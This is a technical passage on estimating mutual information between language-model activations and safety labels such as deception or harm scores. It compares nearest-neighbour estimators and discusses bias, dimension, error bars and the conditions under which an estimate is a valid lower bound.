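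For small classes, the machine-learning library scikit-learn instead lowers $k$ to one less than the class size, and it drops any class with a single member, according to the code in *_mutual_info.py*. The estimate still averages zero for unrelated labels when $k$ is lowered for one class, because the proof applies to each point separately.

Two other features of the code matter more for a lower bound. It replaces negative estimates with zero, so the average estimate in a permutation control will be above zero even when nothing is wrong. It also processes one column at a time, so for a projection to three numbers it returns three separate estimates, not the information in all three together. An analyst who needs the joint estimate or the negative values has to compute the formula directly.

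According to the documentation for scikit-learn's *mutual_info_classif*, treating a continuous variable as discrete, or the reverse, usually gives incorrect results. Here, treating the projected values as discrete is the worse mistake. Each value becomes its own category containing one label, so the estimate equals the full label entropy, as with one-point bins. Treating the label as continuous causes less error in this library because its function for continuous targets first rescales both variables to unit variance. This puts the two labels 2 units apart if the classes are balanced and further apart if they aren't. Neighbours along a single projected coordinate are rarely 2 standard deviations away, so most terms are the same as Ross's.

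### Variables that are partly continuous

Some safety variables are partly discrete and partly continuous. A harm score, for example, might be exactly zero for most answers and vary continuously for the rest. The projection can follow the same pattern if it comes from a feature that is inactive on most inputs. Many examples then have identical values of both variables, so their distance to the $k$-th neighbour is zero.

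Gao and colleagues designed an estimator for such mixtures. It estimates the ratio of the joint probability to the product of the separate probabilities at each point, so it doesn't need any of the three entropies to exist. Let $\rho$ be the joint distance to the $k$-th neighbour:

1. If $\rho = 0$, replace $k$ with $\tilde k$, the number of examples that coincide with the point. Otherwise, set $\tilde k = k$.
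2. Count the other examples within $\rho$ in each variable, this time including those exactly at distance $\rho$. These counts are $n_x$ and $n_y$.
3. Average $\psi(\tilde k) + \log N - \log(n_x+1) - \log(n_y+1)$ over all points.

When all the data are discrete, Gao and colleagues' estimator approaches the plug-in estimate, which computes mutual information from the observed proportions. When all the data are continuous, $\rho$ is never zero and the estimator becomes a version of KSG. With a discrete label and a single continuous number, all $k$ neighbours are in the point's own class if the sample is large enough, and Gao and colleagues say that their estimator then reduces to Ross's.

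With a small fixed $k$, that last equivalence does not hold for the formula as printed, which has $\log(m+1)$ where Ross has $\psi(m)$. If the classes are fully separated and $k=3$, then $m=3$ everywhere and the difference is $\ln 4 - \psi(3) = 0.46$ nat. The estimate for a balanced label that the activations determine completely would then be 0.23 nat instead of 0.69. More data does not reduce this error, because $m$ depends on the mix of classes around a point and not on the sample size. The consistency proof avoids the problem by requiring $k$ to grow with the sample size, but more slowly.

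*Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables with Nearest Neighbors*, by Mesner and Shalizi, gives a corrected estimator. It uses digamma functions without the added 1 where there are no ties, and logarithms where there are. It also counts tied neighbours at any distance, not only at zero. For a yes-or-no label with well-separated codes, it exceeds the Ross estimate by only about $2/N$ nat. In simulations with 100 to 1,000 observations and $k=7$, it was more accurate than two versions of the earlier mixture estimator at every sample size.

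Gao and colleagues tested their mixture estimator in 250 trials per setting. In one test, half the data came from a Gaussian pair with correlation 0.9 and half from four discrete points. Only the mixture estimator's error fell as the sample grew. KSG failed on the discrete points, and adding noise to separate them helped only somewhat.

In another test, closer to the case of a safety label, a discrete variable took the values 0 to 4 with equal probability, and a continuous one was uniform between that value and the value plus 2. The true information is $\ln 5 - \tfrac45\ln 2 = 1.05$ nats. The mixture estimator had a lower error than two binning methods and KSG with added noise. The numeric codes did no harm here because they were 1 apart and neighbouring points in a large sample were much closer than that. The test therefore doesn't show how the estimator performs on activations with a larger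 scale.

Another experiment randomly replaced some values of a count variable with zeros, making it much like a harm score with many zeros. The mixture estimator was the most accurate with 15% extra zeros, and about as accurate as adaptive binning with none.

### Which estimator to use, and how to scale

| Safety variable | Estimator |
|---|---|
| Deceptive or honest | Ross |
| Type of harm, with several categories | Ross |
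| Severity grade from 1 to 5 | Ross, with each grade as a class |
| Continuous score with few repeated values | KSG |
| Score with many exact zeros, and a projection with many exact zeros | Mixture estimator with the Mesner–Shalizi correction |
| Label compared with a probe's yes-or-no output | Plug-in estimate |

Treating severity grades as classes loses nothing in principle, because mutual information does not depend on the order of the categories. Averaged ratings may also belong with the class labels, since three annotators using a 1-to-5 scale can produce only 13 different averages. If the label is yes-or-no and the projection has many repeated values, the Ross estimator still works once the analyst adds tiny random noise to the projection, as *Estimating Mutual Information* recommends for ties.

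The Ross estimator does not require scaling the label. With a single projected number $z$, the activations need no scaling either, because multiplying $z$ by a constant leaves every $m$ unchanged. With several coordinates, their relative scales affect which points are neighbours. CCA already gives each coordinate unit variance on the fitting set. For other projections, the analyst can divide each coordinate by its standard deviation on that set. KSG with a continuous score requires scaling both variables to unit variance.

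Software that requires a numeric label can still give the right answer if the numbers coding the two classes are further apart than the whole range of $Z$. The first KSG algorithm then gives exactly the same estimate as the Ross estimator, provided that each class has more than $k$ members. Popescu, Gerhardus and Runge (2023), in *Non-parametric Conditional Independence Testing for Mixed Continuous-Categorical Variables*, use the limiting case, in which the distance between different categories is infinite.

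Popescu and colleagues compared this infinite distance with the Mesner–Shalizi distance of 1, using 1,000 observations and 100 repetitions per setting. When they squeezed the continuous variables into the range from 0 to 1, the distance of 1 detected fewer real dependencies as $k$ increased, while the infinite distance remained reliable. This happens because no two squeezed points can be more than 1 apart. If a class has $k$ or fewer members, the radius reaches 1, every count covers the whole sample, and the term is zero. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the infinite distance, because they set $k$ as a share of the smallest class for their method and as a share of the whole sample for the other. Part of the improvement may come from the smaller $k$.

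## Bias, variance and the effect of dimension

KSG and the Ross estimator both require the analyst to choose $k$, the number of neighbours. *Advances in Feature Selection with Mutual Information* (2009) reports that a small $k$ gives low bias and high variance, and a large $k$ does the opposite. The number of coordinates usually matters more than $k$. For two continuous variables, the strength of the dependence between them also matters.

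### Choosing k

Both estimators replace the unknown log probability of a neighbourhood with its average, $\psi(k) - \psi(N)$. In a large sample, the standard deviation of the true value around this average is 1.28 nats for $k=1$, 0.63 for $k=3$ and 0.32 for $k=10$. Averaging over all examples reduces this noise, and a larger $k$ reduces it further.

A larger $k$ also widens the neighbourhood, so the density is more likely to vary within it. With one coordinate, the hundredth neighbour is about 100 times as far away as the first. With 20 coordinates, it is only about 1.26 times as far, because volume grows with the twentieth power of distance.

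Zhao and Lai advise using a small $k$ in high dimensions, where bias is the larger error. In low dimensions the squared bias usually shrinks faster than the variance, so the analyst can use a larger $k$. When they tested the Kozachenko–Leonenko entropy estimator on a two-dimensional Gaussian, $k=5$ did better than 1, 10 or 20. Gao and colleagues, who proved that KSG is consistent, give 4 to 8 as the usual range in practice.

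For a yes-or-no label, the bias can be calculated. Let $s$ be the share of the probability inside a point's neighbourhood that belongs to the point's own class. The point's term in the Ross estimator estimates the log of the neighbourhood's probability within the class minus the log of its probability overall, so it averages

$$\ln\frac{s}{p_y},$$

provided that $s$ hardly changes with small changes in the radius. The true mutual information averages the same expression with $P(y \mid z)$ in place of $s$. The bias therefore depends on how far the share in the neighbourhood differs from the probability at the point itself.

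The running example uses $t$ as the only coordinate and 8,000 answers, half of them deceptive. With $k=3$, the neighbourhoods are tiny and the estimate averages 0.49 bit, the true value. With $k=100$, it is still within about 0.01 bit of that value. With $k=1{,}000$, a quarter of each class, it averages about 0.55 bit, which is too high.

The excess comes from answers that lie where the other class is more common. At $t=-1$ most answers are honest, so the neighbourhood of a deceptive answer must extend 1.33 units to include 1,000 other deceptive ones. That neighbourhood is 23% deceptive, although the true probability of deception at $t=-1$ is only 12%. The neighbourhood of an honest answer at the same point extends only 0.32 units and is 87% honest. The two shares add up to 110% instead of 100%. An analyst who wants a lower bound therefore has a reason to keep $k$ small relative to the size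 of the smaller class, even when a larger $k$ gives steadier results.

### Convergence rates

For two continuous variables, Gao and colleagues proved that the bias of KSG is at most of order $n^{-1/(d_X+d_Y)}$ and the variance at most of order $1/n$, both up to powers of $\ln n$. Here $n$ is the number of examples. Their proof covers a version that sets a point's term to zero when its $k$-th neighbour is beyond a certain distance. It assumes that

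- the joint, marginal and conditional densities are bounded;
- the densities are smooth, except on edges of limited extent;
- the joint density does not thin out gradually towards zero.

Zhao and Lai showed that the last condition excludes Gaussians, because it requires the density to stay above a fixed minimum wherever it isn't zero. Their analysis allows Gaussian tails and needs no cut-off, but it assumes the density is smooth everywhere. For a single-number score, their analysis gives the same bias rate. The variance bound holds for any pair of variables with a joint density.

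The next table shows these rates for 8,000 examples. Each dimension count includes the score, so 20 dimensions means a projection to 19 numbers plus the score.

| Total dimensions | Bias rate, $n^{-1/(d_X+d_Y)}$ | Examples needed to halve it | Random error rate, $n^{-1/2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.011 | 32,000 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 0.106 | 128,000 | 0.011 |
| 20 | 0.638 | 8.4 billion | 0.011 |

With more data, bias and random error shrink together in two dimensions, but in 20 dimensions the random error shrinks while the bias barely falls. In the 20-dimensional case, Gao and colleagues' theorem also requires $k$ to be at least 20, because $k$ must exceed $d_X/d_Y = 19$.

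The entries can't be read as errors in nats, because the bounds leave out constants and logarithmic factors, and $\ln 8{,}000$ alone is about 9. The bounds also allow for the worst density that meets the conditions, so the error for a particular density may be smaller. Still, the bias fell at close to the theoretical rate in Zhao and Lai's simulations, which used Gaussian variables with correlations of 0.6, $k=3$ and between 100 and 100,000 examples. In two, three and four total dimensions, it fell as $n$ to the power $-0.50$, $-0.35$ and $-0.27$, compared with $-0.50$, $-0.33$ and $-0.25$ in theory.

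### Noise coordinates

Nearest-neighbour methods rely on some points being much closer than others. If the coordinates are independent and Gaussian, the nearest of 8,000 points in two dimensions is typically at about 1% of the average distance. In 4,096 dimensions it is at about 96.5%, because a squared distance is a sum of thousands of independent terms, and such a sum varies little relative to its size. Real activations have correlated coordinates, which weakens the effect.

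Adding noise coordinates to the running example shows how this affects an estimate. Each added coordinate is an independent Gaussian with standard deviation 1, unrelated to the label, so the true information stays at 0.486 bit. The estimates use Ross's estimator with the maximum norm, $k=3$ and 8,000 answers.

With the maximum norm, a neighbourhood is a box, and the probability inside it is a product with one factor per coordinate. The factors for the noise coordinates are the same for both classes, so they cancel in the share $s$. But every extra coordinate excludes some points, and the box has to grow until it again contains three neighbours from the point's own class. It grows along $t$ as well. For a deceptive answer at $t=1$, where the true probability of deception is 0.88, the formula for $s$ gives the following:

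| Noise coordinates | Half-width of the box at $t=1$ | Deceptive share inside it | Average estimate over all answers (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.8 | 0.51 | 0.08 |

Adding ten noise coordinates lowers the estimate by only 0.01 or 0.02 bit, close to the random error of a single sample, even though the box now reaches from about 0 to 2. The drop is small because the shares act like predicted probabilities. An underconfident prediction scores worse on typical answers but better on misleading ones, so slightly wrong predictions reduce the average score only a little.

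With 100 noise coordinates, the box covers most of both classes and the estimate is about half the true value. Increasing the data to 8 million answers barely helps, since the box's half-width falls only from 2.6 to 2.2 and the estimate rises to about 0.32 bit.

Projection works far better here. If the analyst fits CCA on 4,000 of the original 8,000 answers, the resulting direction holds about 0.47 bit, by the same large-sample approximation as before. Projecting the other 4,000 answers onto that direction gives a single number per answer, and the Ross estimator can measure the information in that number with almost no bias.

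Noise lowers these estimates, whereas a large $k$ raised them. The difference comes from how the radius depends on the label. With 100 noise coordinates, the half-width is 2.62 for a deceptive answer at $t=1$ and 2.64 for one at $t=-1$. Both classes have almost the same neighbourhood at any given point, so the two shares add up to almost exactly 1. The shares are therefore real predicted probabilities, and wrong probabilities can only lower the average logarithm.

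Rare labels are more difficult. Suppose 64 of 8,000 answers (0.8%) are deceptive. With $t$ and two noise coordinates, the box around a typical deceptive answer then has a half-width of about 0.7, compared with 0.18 when the classes are balanced. The boxes around honest answers are much smaller. The half-width therefore depends strongly on the label, and the two shares no longer have to add up to 1, so the error could go in either direction.

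In published results, estimates usually move towards zero as dimension grows. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables with Nearest Neighbors* proves that its estimate of conditional mutual information tends to zero when the sample size is fixed and the number of conditioning variables grows, provided that the new variables keep adding entropy. The theorem concerns the dimension of the conditioning variables, not of the activations, but the cause is similar. *Generalizing Geometric Partition Entropy for the Estimation of Mutual Information* found that KSG estimates fell while the true value rose, and it also attributes this to neighbourhoods that grow with dimension and take in too many points.

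### Redundant coordinates and scale

A coordinate is redundant if it is a function of others already in the vector. Adding one, like adding a noise coordinate, leaves the true mutual information unchanged. Activation vectors contain many nearly redundant coordinates, so it matters whether the estimate also stays the same.

Carrara and Ernst (2019), in *On The Estimation Of Mutual Information*, compared the effects of adding redundant variables and adding noise. They used data from a simulated particle-physics search, with eight basic variables and ten more computed from them. Adding the ten redundant variables hardly affected the KSG estimate of the variables' information about the type of event. After the researchers shuffled those ten variables to turn them into noise, the estimate deteriorated quickly. *Using Monte Carlo Tree Search to Calculate Mutual Information in High Dimensions* (Carrara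 and Ernst, 2023) adds that KSG handles most redundant variables well only while the number of dimensions is small.

An exact copy of a coordinate has no effect under the maximum norm, because the largest difference stays the same. Under the Euclidean norm, the coordinate counts twice. A scaled-up copy changes the result under either norm. If the analyst adds the coordinate $10t$ to the running example with 100 noise coordinates, the box can extend only a tenth as far along $t$ as along the others. Its half-width along $t$ falls from 2.6 to about 0.3, and the estimate rises from 0.25 to 0.49 bit, although the new coordinate adds no information.

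The scale of the variables can also distort the estimate. When Carrara and Ernst multiplied one of two correlated Gaussian variables by 100,000 in their 2019 tests, the KSG estimate became useless. In another test, with eight correlated Gaussian variables, four on each side, they gradually scaled up one side and the estimate deteriorated quickly. Using 100,000 points instead of 10,000 hardly helped. Two analysts who scale the same activations differently can therefore report different amounts of information, so a report should state the scaling.

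Carrara and Ernst's 2023 paper proposes searching for the subset of coordinates with the highest KSG estimate. They reason that leaving out an informative coordinate lowers the true mutual information, while keeping a noisy one lowers the estimate, so the highest estimate should be closest to the truth. To support this, they cite a benchmark by Czyż and colleagues, in which KSG was accurate on 17 of 40 datasets, too low on 23 and too high on none. The search takes nearly a day for about 200 coordinates, so it would be too slow for a full activation vector.

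Like max-slicing, the search can overfit, so the analyst should estimate the information again on held-out data.

### Strong dependence

Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014) showed in *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* that the number of examples KSG needs grows exponentially with the true mutual information, even when each variable has only one coordinate.

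The proof uses the largest value that KSG can return. In the first KSG algorithm, the $k$-th neighbour lies on the edge of the square in one variable and inside it in the other. The strict counts are therefore at least $k-1$ in one variable and $k$ in the other. Putting these minimum counts into the formula gives

$$\hat I \le \psi(k) + \psi(n) - \psi(k) - \psi(k+1) = \psi(n) - \psi(k+1).$$

The second algorithm has the same ceiling, which is 7.28 nats (10.5 bits) with 8,000 examples and $k=5$. Because $\psi(n)$ is close to $\ln n$, raising the ceiling by one bit takes twice as many examples. A ceiling of 20 bits would require about 5.8 million examples.

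The cause is again the assumption that density is constant inside a neighbourhood. When one variable nearly determines the other, the points lie along a thin curve. A square that contains $k$ of them is mostly empty, so the estimator spreads their probability over too large an area and underestimates the joint density. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan consider $X$ uniform on $[0, 1]$ and $Y$ equal to $X$ plus uniform noise of width $\eta$. As $\eta$ shrinks, the true information grows like $\ln(1/\eta)$. In their simulations, the sample size needed for an error of at most 0.1 nat grew exponentially with the true information and was larger than the theoretical minimum.

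Their remedy, the local nonuniformity correction, estimates the region that the neighbours really occupy:

1. Run PCA on the $k$ nearest neighbours of each point, to find the directions in which they spread.
2. Draw a rotated rectangle along those directions that covers the neighbours, and compute its volume $\bar V$.
3. Divide $\bar V$ by $V$, the volume of the original upright rectangle. If the ratio is below a threshold, record its logarithm. Otherwise, record zero.
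4. Subtract the average of the recorded values from the KSG estimate.

The logarithms are negative, so the correction raises the estimate. The threshold is needed because a rotated rectangle around a few points tends to be smaller than the upright one even when the density is constant. In tests on several noisy functional relationships, with 5,000 examples and $k=5$, the corrected estimator did better than KSG and three other methods, especially when there was little noise. KSG's estimates levelled off at the limit set by the sample size.

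However, the correction makes the estimator more sensitive to redundant coordinates. Carrara and Ernst (2019) report that adding a redundant copy of a coordinate usually shrinks the rotated volume, so the corrected estimate rises while the true mutual information stays the same. They also tried correcting the volumes in $X$ and $Y$ separately, but the estimate still rose. The correction is therefore a poor choice for a lower bound.

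### Bias below the ceiling

The ceiling does not indicate the error when the true information is below it. Gorle and Weissman (2026), in *A Poisson Transition and Bias Law for KSG Mutual-Information Estimation*, calculated that error for one family of distributions. The input $X$ is a Gaussian vector with $p$ independent coordinates, and $Y$ is a slightly scaled-down copy of $X$ with Gaussian noise added. The true information $I$ is known exactly and increases as the noise decreases.

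Their results depend on the resolution parameter

$$u = n\,e^{-I},$$

with $I$ in nats. It compares two distances: apart from a factor for the local density, $u^{1/p}$ is the width of the noise divided by the spacing between neighbouring inputs. When $u$ is small, the points are too far apart for the estimator to detect how narrow the noise is.

Gorle and Weissman let the sample grow and the noise shrink together, so that $u$ approaches a fixed positive value. They proved that the random variation of the estimate then disappears, but its error converges to a bias that need not be zero. This is consistent with the consistency proofs, which assume a fixed distribution as the sample grows.

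The bias is large in ordinary sample sizes too. With $n = 8{,}000$, $k=5$ and $u=10$, the true information is $\ln 800 = 6.68$ nats, or 9.64 bits. This is 0.86 bit below the ceiling in every dimension. Gorle and Weissman averaged the error over 30 datasets:

| Dimension $p$ of each variable | Average error (bits) | Saturated neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.41 | 4.7% |
| 2 | −1.05 | 1.2% |
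| 4 | −2.40 | 0.03% |

A neighbourhood is saturated when its two counts are as low as they can be, so that its term equals the ceiling. In this table, the largest error occurs where the share of saturated neighbourhoods is lowest, so a low share does not show that the estimate is reliable.

Repeating the measurement would not reveal the problem either. With $p=4$ and $u=1$, the average error was −4.38 bits, while the standard deviation between datasets was only 0.012 bit. Error bars based on that spread would miss nearly all of the error.

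Gorle and Weissman also tried to correct the bias by estimating $u$ from the share of saturated neighbourhoods. With $p=4$ and $u$ about 0.75, this reduced the typical error from 4.67 to 0.85 bits. Using the true $u$ reduced it to 0.014 bits, so the bias formula is accurate and most of the remaining error comes from estimating $u$. The correction also assumes the Gaussian model, for which they found a simpler and more accurate estimator based on the variance of $X-Y$.

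The bias can be positive. For $p=4$ and $k=5$, Gorle and Weissman calculated a limiting bias of −0.11 bit at $u=10^4$, but +0.04 bit at $u=10^6$ and +0.004 bit at $u=10^{12}$. Where the limiting bias is positive, the probability that the estimate exceeds the true information approaches 1 as the sample grows. The excess is small, but it means that the absence of overestimates in the 40 datasets does not hold in general, and that a usually negative bias is not enough to make a particular estimate a valid lower bound.

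### What carries over to a yes-or-no label

The problem with strong dependence largely disappears for a yes-or-no label. The true information cannot exceed 1 bit, or 0.693 nat, so $e^I$ is at most 2 and the exponential requirement is trivial. When dependence is very strong, the two classes hardly overlap, and the Ross estimator returns almost exactly the label entropy, which is the correct answer.

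Gorle and Weissman's bias figures do not apply to a label either, because their proof requires two continuous Gaussian variables. If the analyst computes $u$ for a label anyway, the result is at least $n/2$, which is 4,000 for 8,000 examples.

A continuous harm score could in principle have either problem, but only if its dependence on the activations were extremely strong. If a one-dimensional projection of the activations and a harm score are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.99, their mutual information is 1.96 nats, or 2.8 bits. With 8,000 examples, $u$ is about 1,130, more than a hundred times the value at which the one-dimensional bias was −0.41 bit. Strong dependence is a more serious problem when both variables are activation vectors, for example from neighbouring layers, because they can share far more than a few bits.

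The effects of $k$, noise coordinates and scaling do carry over, as the running example shows. The theorem's exponent $1/(d_X+d_Y)$ doesn't apply to a label, because a label has no continuous dimension to add. But the neighbourhoods still have to shrink in all $d$ coordinates of the projection, and their radius shrinks only roughly as $(k/N_y)^{1/d}$, where $N_y$ is the size of the point's own class. Doubling the class size halves the radius when there is one coordinate, but reduces it by only about 3% when there are 20.

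## When the estimate is a valid lower bound

Treating the estimate as a lower bound on the information in the activations means asserting two inequalities at once:

$$\hat I(Z;Y) \;\le\; I(Z;Y) \;\le\; I(T;Y).$$

The argument has five premises:

1. The analyst fixed the projection without using the evaluation examples.
2. The projection holds at most as much information about the label as the full activation vector.
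3. The estimate does not exceed the true information in the projection.
4. The evaluation examples are independent of each other.
5. The analyst did not pick the layer, $k$ or projection because it gave the highest score.

The data processing inequality proves only premise 2, the right-hand inequality. The left-hand inequality concerns a particular sample and can fail by chance in any sample. An analyst can only limit how often it fails, and that requires the other premises. Held-out data satisfies premise 1, since an overfitted projection can make pure noise look fully informative only on the examples used to fit it.

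### Which way the estimator errs

Nearest-neighbour estimates are often too low, but no general theorem establishes the sign of their error. Gao and colleagues proved rates that limit only the size of the bias, and Gorle and Weissman found small positive biases in some cases.

Holmes and Nemenman (2019), in *Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data with error bars*, explain why the estimate can be biased in either direction when $k$ is small. Wide neighbourhoods blur fine structure, which lowers the estimate. Random variation in the neighbour counts raises it, because the formula subtracts the digamma function $\psi(n)$ of each count $n$, and that function flattens as $n$ grows. For example, if two points have counts of 1 and 5 instead of 3 and 3, the average of $-\psi(n)$ is 0.46 nat higher. Which effect is larger depends on the data.

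Ross argues that, for a label, the error from averaging the density over a neighbourhood is insignificant except in very small datasets. This does not hold when $k$ is large. In the running example, the same estimator was about 0.06 bit too high with $k = 1{,}000$.

When the activations hold no information, the estimates have no downward bias. They average zero, which is the true value, so roughly half of them are too high.

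An estimator can therefore be conservative on average and still exceed the truth often. Suppose its bias is −0.01 bit, its standard error is 0.03 bit and its errors are roughly Gaussian. It then exceeds the true value in 37% of samples. For that to happen in only 5% of samples, the bias would have to be −0.049 bit, or 1.645 standard errors. Since nobody can arrange for the bias to be that large, the analyst has to subtract a margin instead:

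$$\hat I(Z;Y) - 1.645 \times \text{standard error}.$$

This is a lower bound with about 95% confidence, as long as any upward bias is small compared with the standard error.

### Error bars from subsamples

The margin requires a standard error, and the analyst usually has only one dataset. Holmes and Nemenman use the fact that the estimate is an average over $N$ points, so its variance should be about $B/N$ for some constant $B$. In their simulations with Gaussian variables, this held for samples of more than 50 points. They find $B$ as follows:

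1. Split the data at random into $n$ subsets of equal size that do not overlap.
2. Compute the estimate on each subset. The variance of these $n$ values is the variance for samples of size $N/n$.
3. Repeat for several values of $n$, such as 2 to 10, and fit $B/N$ to the results.
4. Use the fitted $B$ to calculate the variance for the full sample.

They warn against making many random splits with the same $n$ and averaging them, because different splits of the same data are not independent.

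In one of their tests, KSG estimates from 20 separate datasets of 200 points had a standard deviation of 0.12 bit. That implies $B \approx 2.9$, and a standard error of about 0.054 bit for 1,000 points.

The same subsets can be used to check for bias. If the estimates drift by more than their error bars as the subsets get smaller, the estimator is biased at those sample sizes. With 400 points from two correlated Gaussians, Holmes and Nemenman found a clear downward bias for $k=20$ and needlessly noisy results for $k=1$, while $k=4$ gave steady estimates with small errors. They recommend choosing the $k$ with no significant drift and the smallest variance, and they want stability over about a tenfold range of sample sizes before calling an estimate unbiased. Estimates that fall as the subsets shrink suggest a downward bias, which is harmless for a lower bound, but estimates that rise suggest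 an upward bias, which could make the bound invalid.

Holmes and Nemenman advise against extrapolating the drift to an infinite sample and subtracting the bias, because they don't know how KSG's bias depends on $N$.

Rare labels limit the method. If 64 of 8,000 answers are deceptive, each of ten subsets contains about six deceptive answers, barely enough to find a third neighbour in the same class. The analyst then has to use fewer subsets, which makes the standard error less certain.

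### Why the bootstrap misleads

The bootstrap, the usual way to get error bars from one dataset, can bias nearest-neighbour estimates. It repeats the estimate on many samples, each made by drawing $N$ examples from the data with replacement. These samples contain copies, which nearest-neighbour methods treat as extremely close neighbours. Einig and colleagues also warn that duplicates can seriously bias these estimates.

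Holmes and Nemenman bootstrapped a dataset of 200 points drawn from a distribution with a true mutual information of 0.32 bits. The bootstrapped estimates averaged 1.32 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.21 bits, nearly twice the 0.12 bits they had measured across separate datasets.

Labels have the same problem, because copying an answer also copies its label. In a large bootstrap sample, about 63% of examples have at least one copy. Suppose the label is balanced and unrelated to the projection, and tiny random noise separates the copies. The Ross estimator with $k=3$ should average zero, but on the bootstrap samples it averages about 0.24 bit.

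The bootstrap works better for quantities that don't depend on distances between examples. *Mutual Information and Conditional Mean Prediction Error* uses it for lower bounds calculated from prediction errors, and the intervals performed well with only 25 or 50 samples. That paper also proposes a composite estimate, which is the larger of the nearest-neighbour estimate and the lower end of the bootstrap interval. The composite reduces underestimation, but it keeps every overestimate from the nearest-neighbour method, so it is not a lower bound.

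### What a permutation control shows

If none of 999 shuffles in a permutation control gives an estimate as high as the real one, the $p$-value is 1 in 1,000, and the analyst can reject the hypothesis that the projection has no information about the label.

The control tests whether there is any information, not how much. If the real estimate is 0.30 bit and the shuffled ones lie between −0.03 and 0.03, the true value is very unlikely to be zero, but it could still be 0.25. The spread of the shuffled estimates can't replace the standard error, because it measures variation when there is no dependence. *Estimating Mutual Information* recommends a $k$ of 2 to 4 for measuring information but up to about $N/2$ for testing independence, since a large $k$ reduces random error and, when the variables are independent, causes no systematic error.

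The steps the analyst repeats determine what the control can detect. In the earlier case of 2,000 examples with 400 coordinates of pure noise, fitting and evaluating CCA on the same data gives 0.16 bit of apparent information.

- If the analyst keeps the finished projection and shuffles the labels, the estimates average zero. The 0.16 bit then looks like a real effect.
- If the analyst shuffles the labels first and fits CCA again each time, the shuffled results are also about 0.16 bit, and the problem is obvious.

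Holmes and Nemenman note that when the two variables are projections of much larger ones, a shuffle can't remove the dependence along every direction of the data at once. In a finite sample, shuffled labels still correlate by chance with some of the thousands of directions, and CCA will find those directions. The control therefore has to repeat every step that uses labels, including the choice of layer.

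### Many tokens from one prompt

A language model produces an activation vector for every token, so 100 answers of 80 tokens each give 8,000 vectors. But if the label describes the whole answer, there are only 100 independent labels.

Suppose one coordinate reflects the prompt's topic, which is unrelated to deception. The coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts but varies by only 0.0001 within a prompt. Nearly every vector's three nearest neighbours then come from the same answer as the vector and share its label. The Ross estimator therefore returns almost 1 bit for a balanced label, as it would if the coordinate separated the labels perfectly, even though the coordinate would be useless for predicting deception in a new prompt.

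Shuffling the labels of individual tokens would not expose this, because tokens from the same answer would no longer share a label and the estimate would fall back to about zero. The analyst has to shuffle labels between whole answers, so that all 80 tokens in an answer keep a common label. The shuffled estimates are then also close to 1 bit.

Held-out data has the same weakness if the analyst splits it by token. Tokens from one answer then appear in both the fitting and evaluation sets, and a direction that only identifies the 100 answers will seem to generalise. Splits and subsamples should keep all the tokens from a prompt and its answers together. The simplest remedy for the estimate itself is to use one vector per prompt.

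Weaker dependence can still make error bars too small. If the terms in an average have a correlation of $r$ within groups of $m$ tokens, the variance of the average is $1 + (m-1)r$ times what it would be for independent terms. With groups of 80 tokens and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 8.9, so 8,000 tokens give about the same precision as 900 independent ones. The same problem can arise with frames from a single robot trajectory, such as those in the wax data of Kim and colleagues.

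Some results suggest that nearest-neighbour methods tolerate dependence between observations. In *Nearest-Neighbor Radii under Dependent Sampling*, Gao, Hou and Lin (2026) studied sequences in which this dependence fades exponentially as observations get further apart in the sequence. They proved that the typical distance to the $k$-th neighbour shrinks at the same rate as for independent data, although it varies more around that rate. Their upper bound requires $k$ to be at least of order $\log n$, and it applies to distances, not information estimates. The result also doesn't support pooling an answer's tokens, because they all share the answer's label and so the dependence between them doesn't fade.

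### Picking the best of 40 layers

Researchers often estimate the information in every layer and report the highest estimate. Suppose a model has 40 layers that all carry the same true information, and the estimates are unbiased, with independent Gaussian errors and a standard error of 0.03 bit. The largest of the 40 errors averages 2.16 standard errors, so the reported maximum is too high by 0.065 bit on average.

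Subtracting the usual margin from each layer's estimate doesn't solve the problem. Each layer's 95% lower bound fails 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one of the 40 fails is $1 - 0.95^{40}$, or 87%. The analyst reports the highest bound, which is also the one most likely to be wrong.

Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their errors are correlated and the average excess is smaller than this. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.75, the excess falls by half, to about 0.032 bit. Trying several values of $k$ or several token positions adds candidates, which increases the excess again.

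The analyst can handle this soundly in two ways. The first is to choose the layer on the fitting set and evaluate only that layer on the held-out examples, which keeps the ordinary margin of 0.049 bit. The second is to evaluate all 40 layers with a Bonferroni correction, which raises the confidence level for each layer from 95% to 99.875% and widens the margin to 3.02 standard errors, or 0.091 bit. The correction is valid whatever the correlation between layers, but the margin can be wider than necessary when the correlation is high.

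Holmes and Nemenman's rule selects $k$ for stability and low variance, which is less risky than picking the $k$ with the highest score. The rule also uses the data, so the analyst should apply it only to the fitting set.

### A limit on any distribution-free bound

The 1.645-standard-error margin relies on assumptions about bias. A stronger guarantee would hold for every possible distribution. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that no such guarantee can certify a large amount of information. Take any method that, for every distribution, returns a value at or below the true mutual information at least 99% of the time. Given $N \ge 50$ independent samples from any distribution, the method's output is, with a probability of at least 96%, no more than

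$$2\ln N + 5 \text{ nats}.$$

The proof starts with entropy because the mutual information between two discrete variables cannot exceed the entropy of either one. Given a distribution with a huge number of rare values, we can construct a second that keeps the common values but spreads the remaining probability evenly over a limited number of rare ones, on the order of $N^2$. In a sample of $N$, the rare values almost never repeat under either distribution, so the pattern of repeats can't be used to tell which distribution the sample came from. The second distribution has an entropy of only about $2\ln N$ plus a constant. A method that gives a valid lower bound for it must return a small value, and must therefore do the same for the first distribution. The result extends to continuous variables because their mutual information is the highest value that any binning can give.

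McAllester and Stratos point out that the limit also applies to lower bounds obtained through the data processing inequality. The limit could make it much harder to measure the information that two layers share, which may be hundreds of bits. With 1,000 examples, no distribution-free method can reliably certify more than 18.8 nats, or 27 bits.

The limit has no effect for a yes-or-no label, because the true information is at most 0.693 nat and the limit is 12.8 nats even with 50 examples. The theorem doesn't rule out a distribution-free lower bound for a label, but neither KSG nor the Ross estimator provides one.

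### A bound from a probe's probabilities

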